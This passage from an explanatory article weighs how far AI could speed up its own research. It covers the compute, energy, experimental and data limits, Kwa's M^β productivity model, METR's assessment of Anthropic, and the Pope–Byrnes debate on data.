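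A proof checker can reject a wrong proof, but it can't show which idea to pursue, and there are far too many possible proofs to try at random. So the models must have some of the discernment that Byrnes describes, at least in mathematics. It is less clear whether they can build on their own discoveries for years without people to choose the problems and tidy up the results.

### Chips, energy, experiments and data

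Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. A million copies working as AI researchers would also compete for chips with their own experiments. Companies are spending heavily to get more chips. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

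Energy will become a tighter limit if training runs keep growing. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, training GPT-6 Astra took about 10¹⁵ joules, which a large power station produces in 12 days. If training compute grows fivefold each year for five more years, a run on equally efficient chips would need the output of about 100 such stations for a year. Chips will improve, but they would have to become many times more efficient to sustain this growth without an enormous expansion of the electricity supply.

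Research also involves work that faster coding does not speed up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, but the company's overall pace had only about doubled. METR considered the employees' informal answers very weak evidence.

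In a note that METR (2026) published in July, the researcher Thomas Kwa modelled how individual gains translate into research output. If coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and AI multiplies the amount of code by M, one standard economic formula gives a gain of

M^β

Under Kwa's assumptions, a researcher who spends half their time coding and produces eight times as much code becomes about 2.8 times as productive. One assumption is that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, and the other half of the work takes as long as before, even instant coding would only double output. The gain is also smaller if AI mainly speeds up less important code or simply writes longer programs. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

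Some of the delay in AI research comes from training runs, because researchers may not know whether an idea works until they have trained a large model with it. These delays are still short compared with evolutionary timescales. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much the need for data will slow AI. Pope doubts that AI can become competent in a new field without gathering data from it, just as human science stalls without experiments. Byrnes agrees that data matter but thinks good judgement matters more. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and he says that many published results still have not been properly analysed. A capable AI might therefore discover things in existing data that people have missed.

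METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Its assessment covered AI research, where most experiments run on computers. In medicine, a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly AI designs the treatment.
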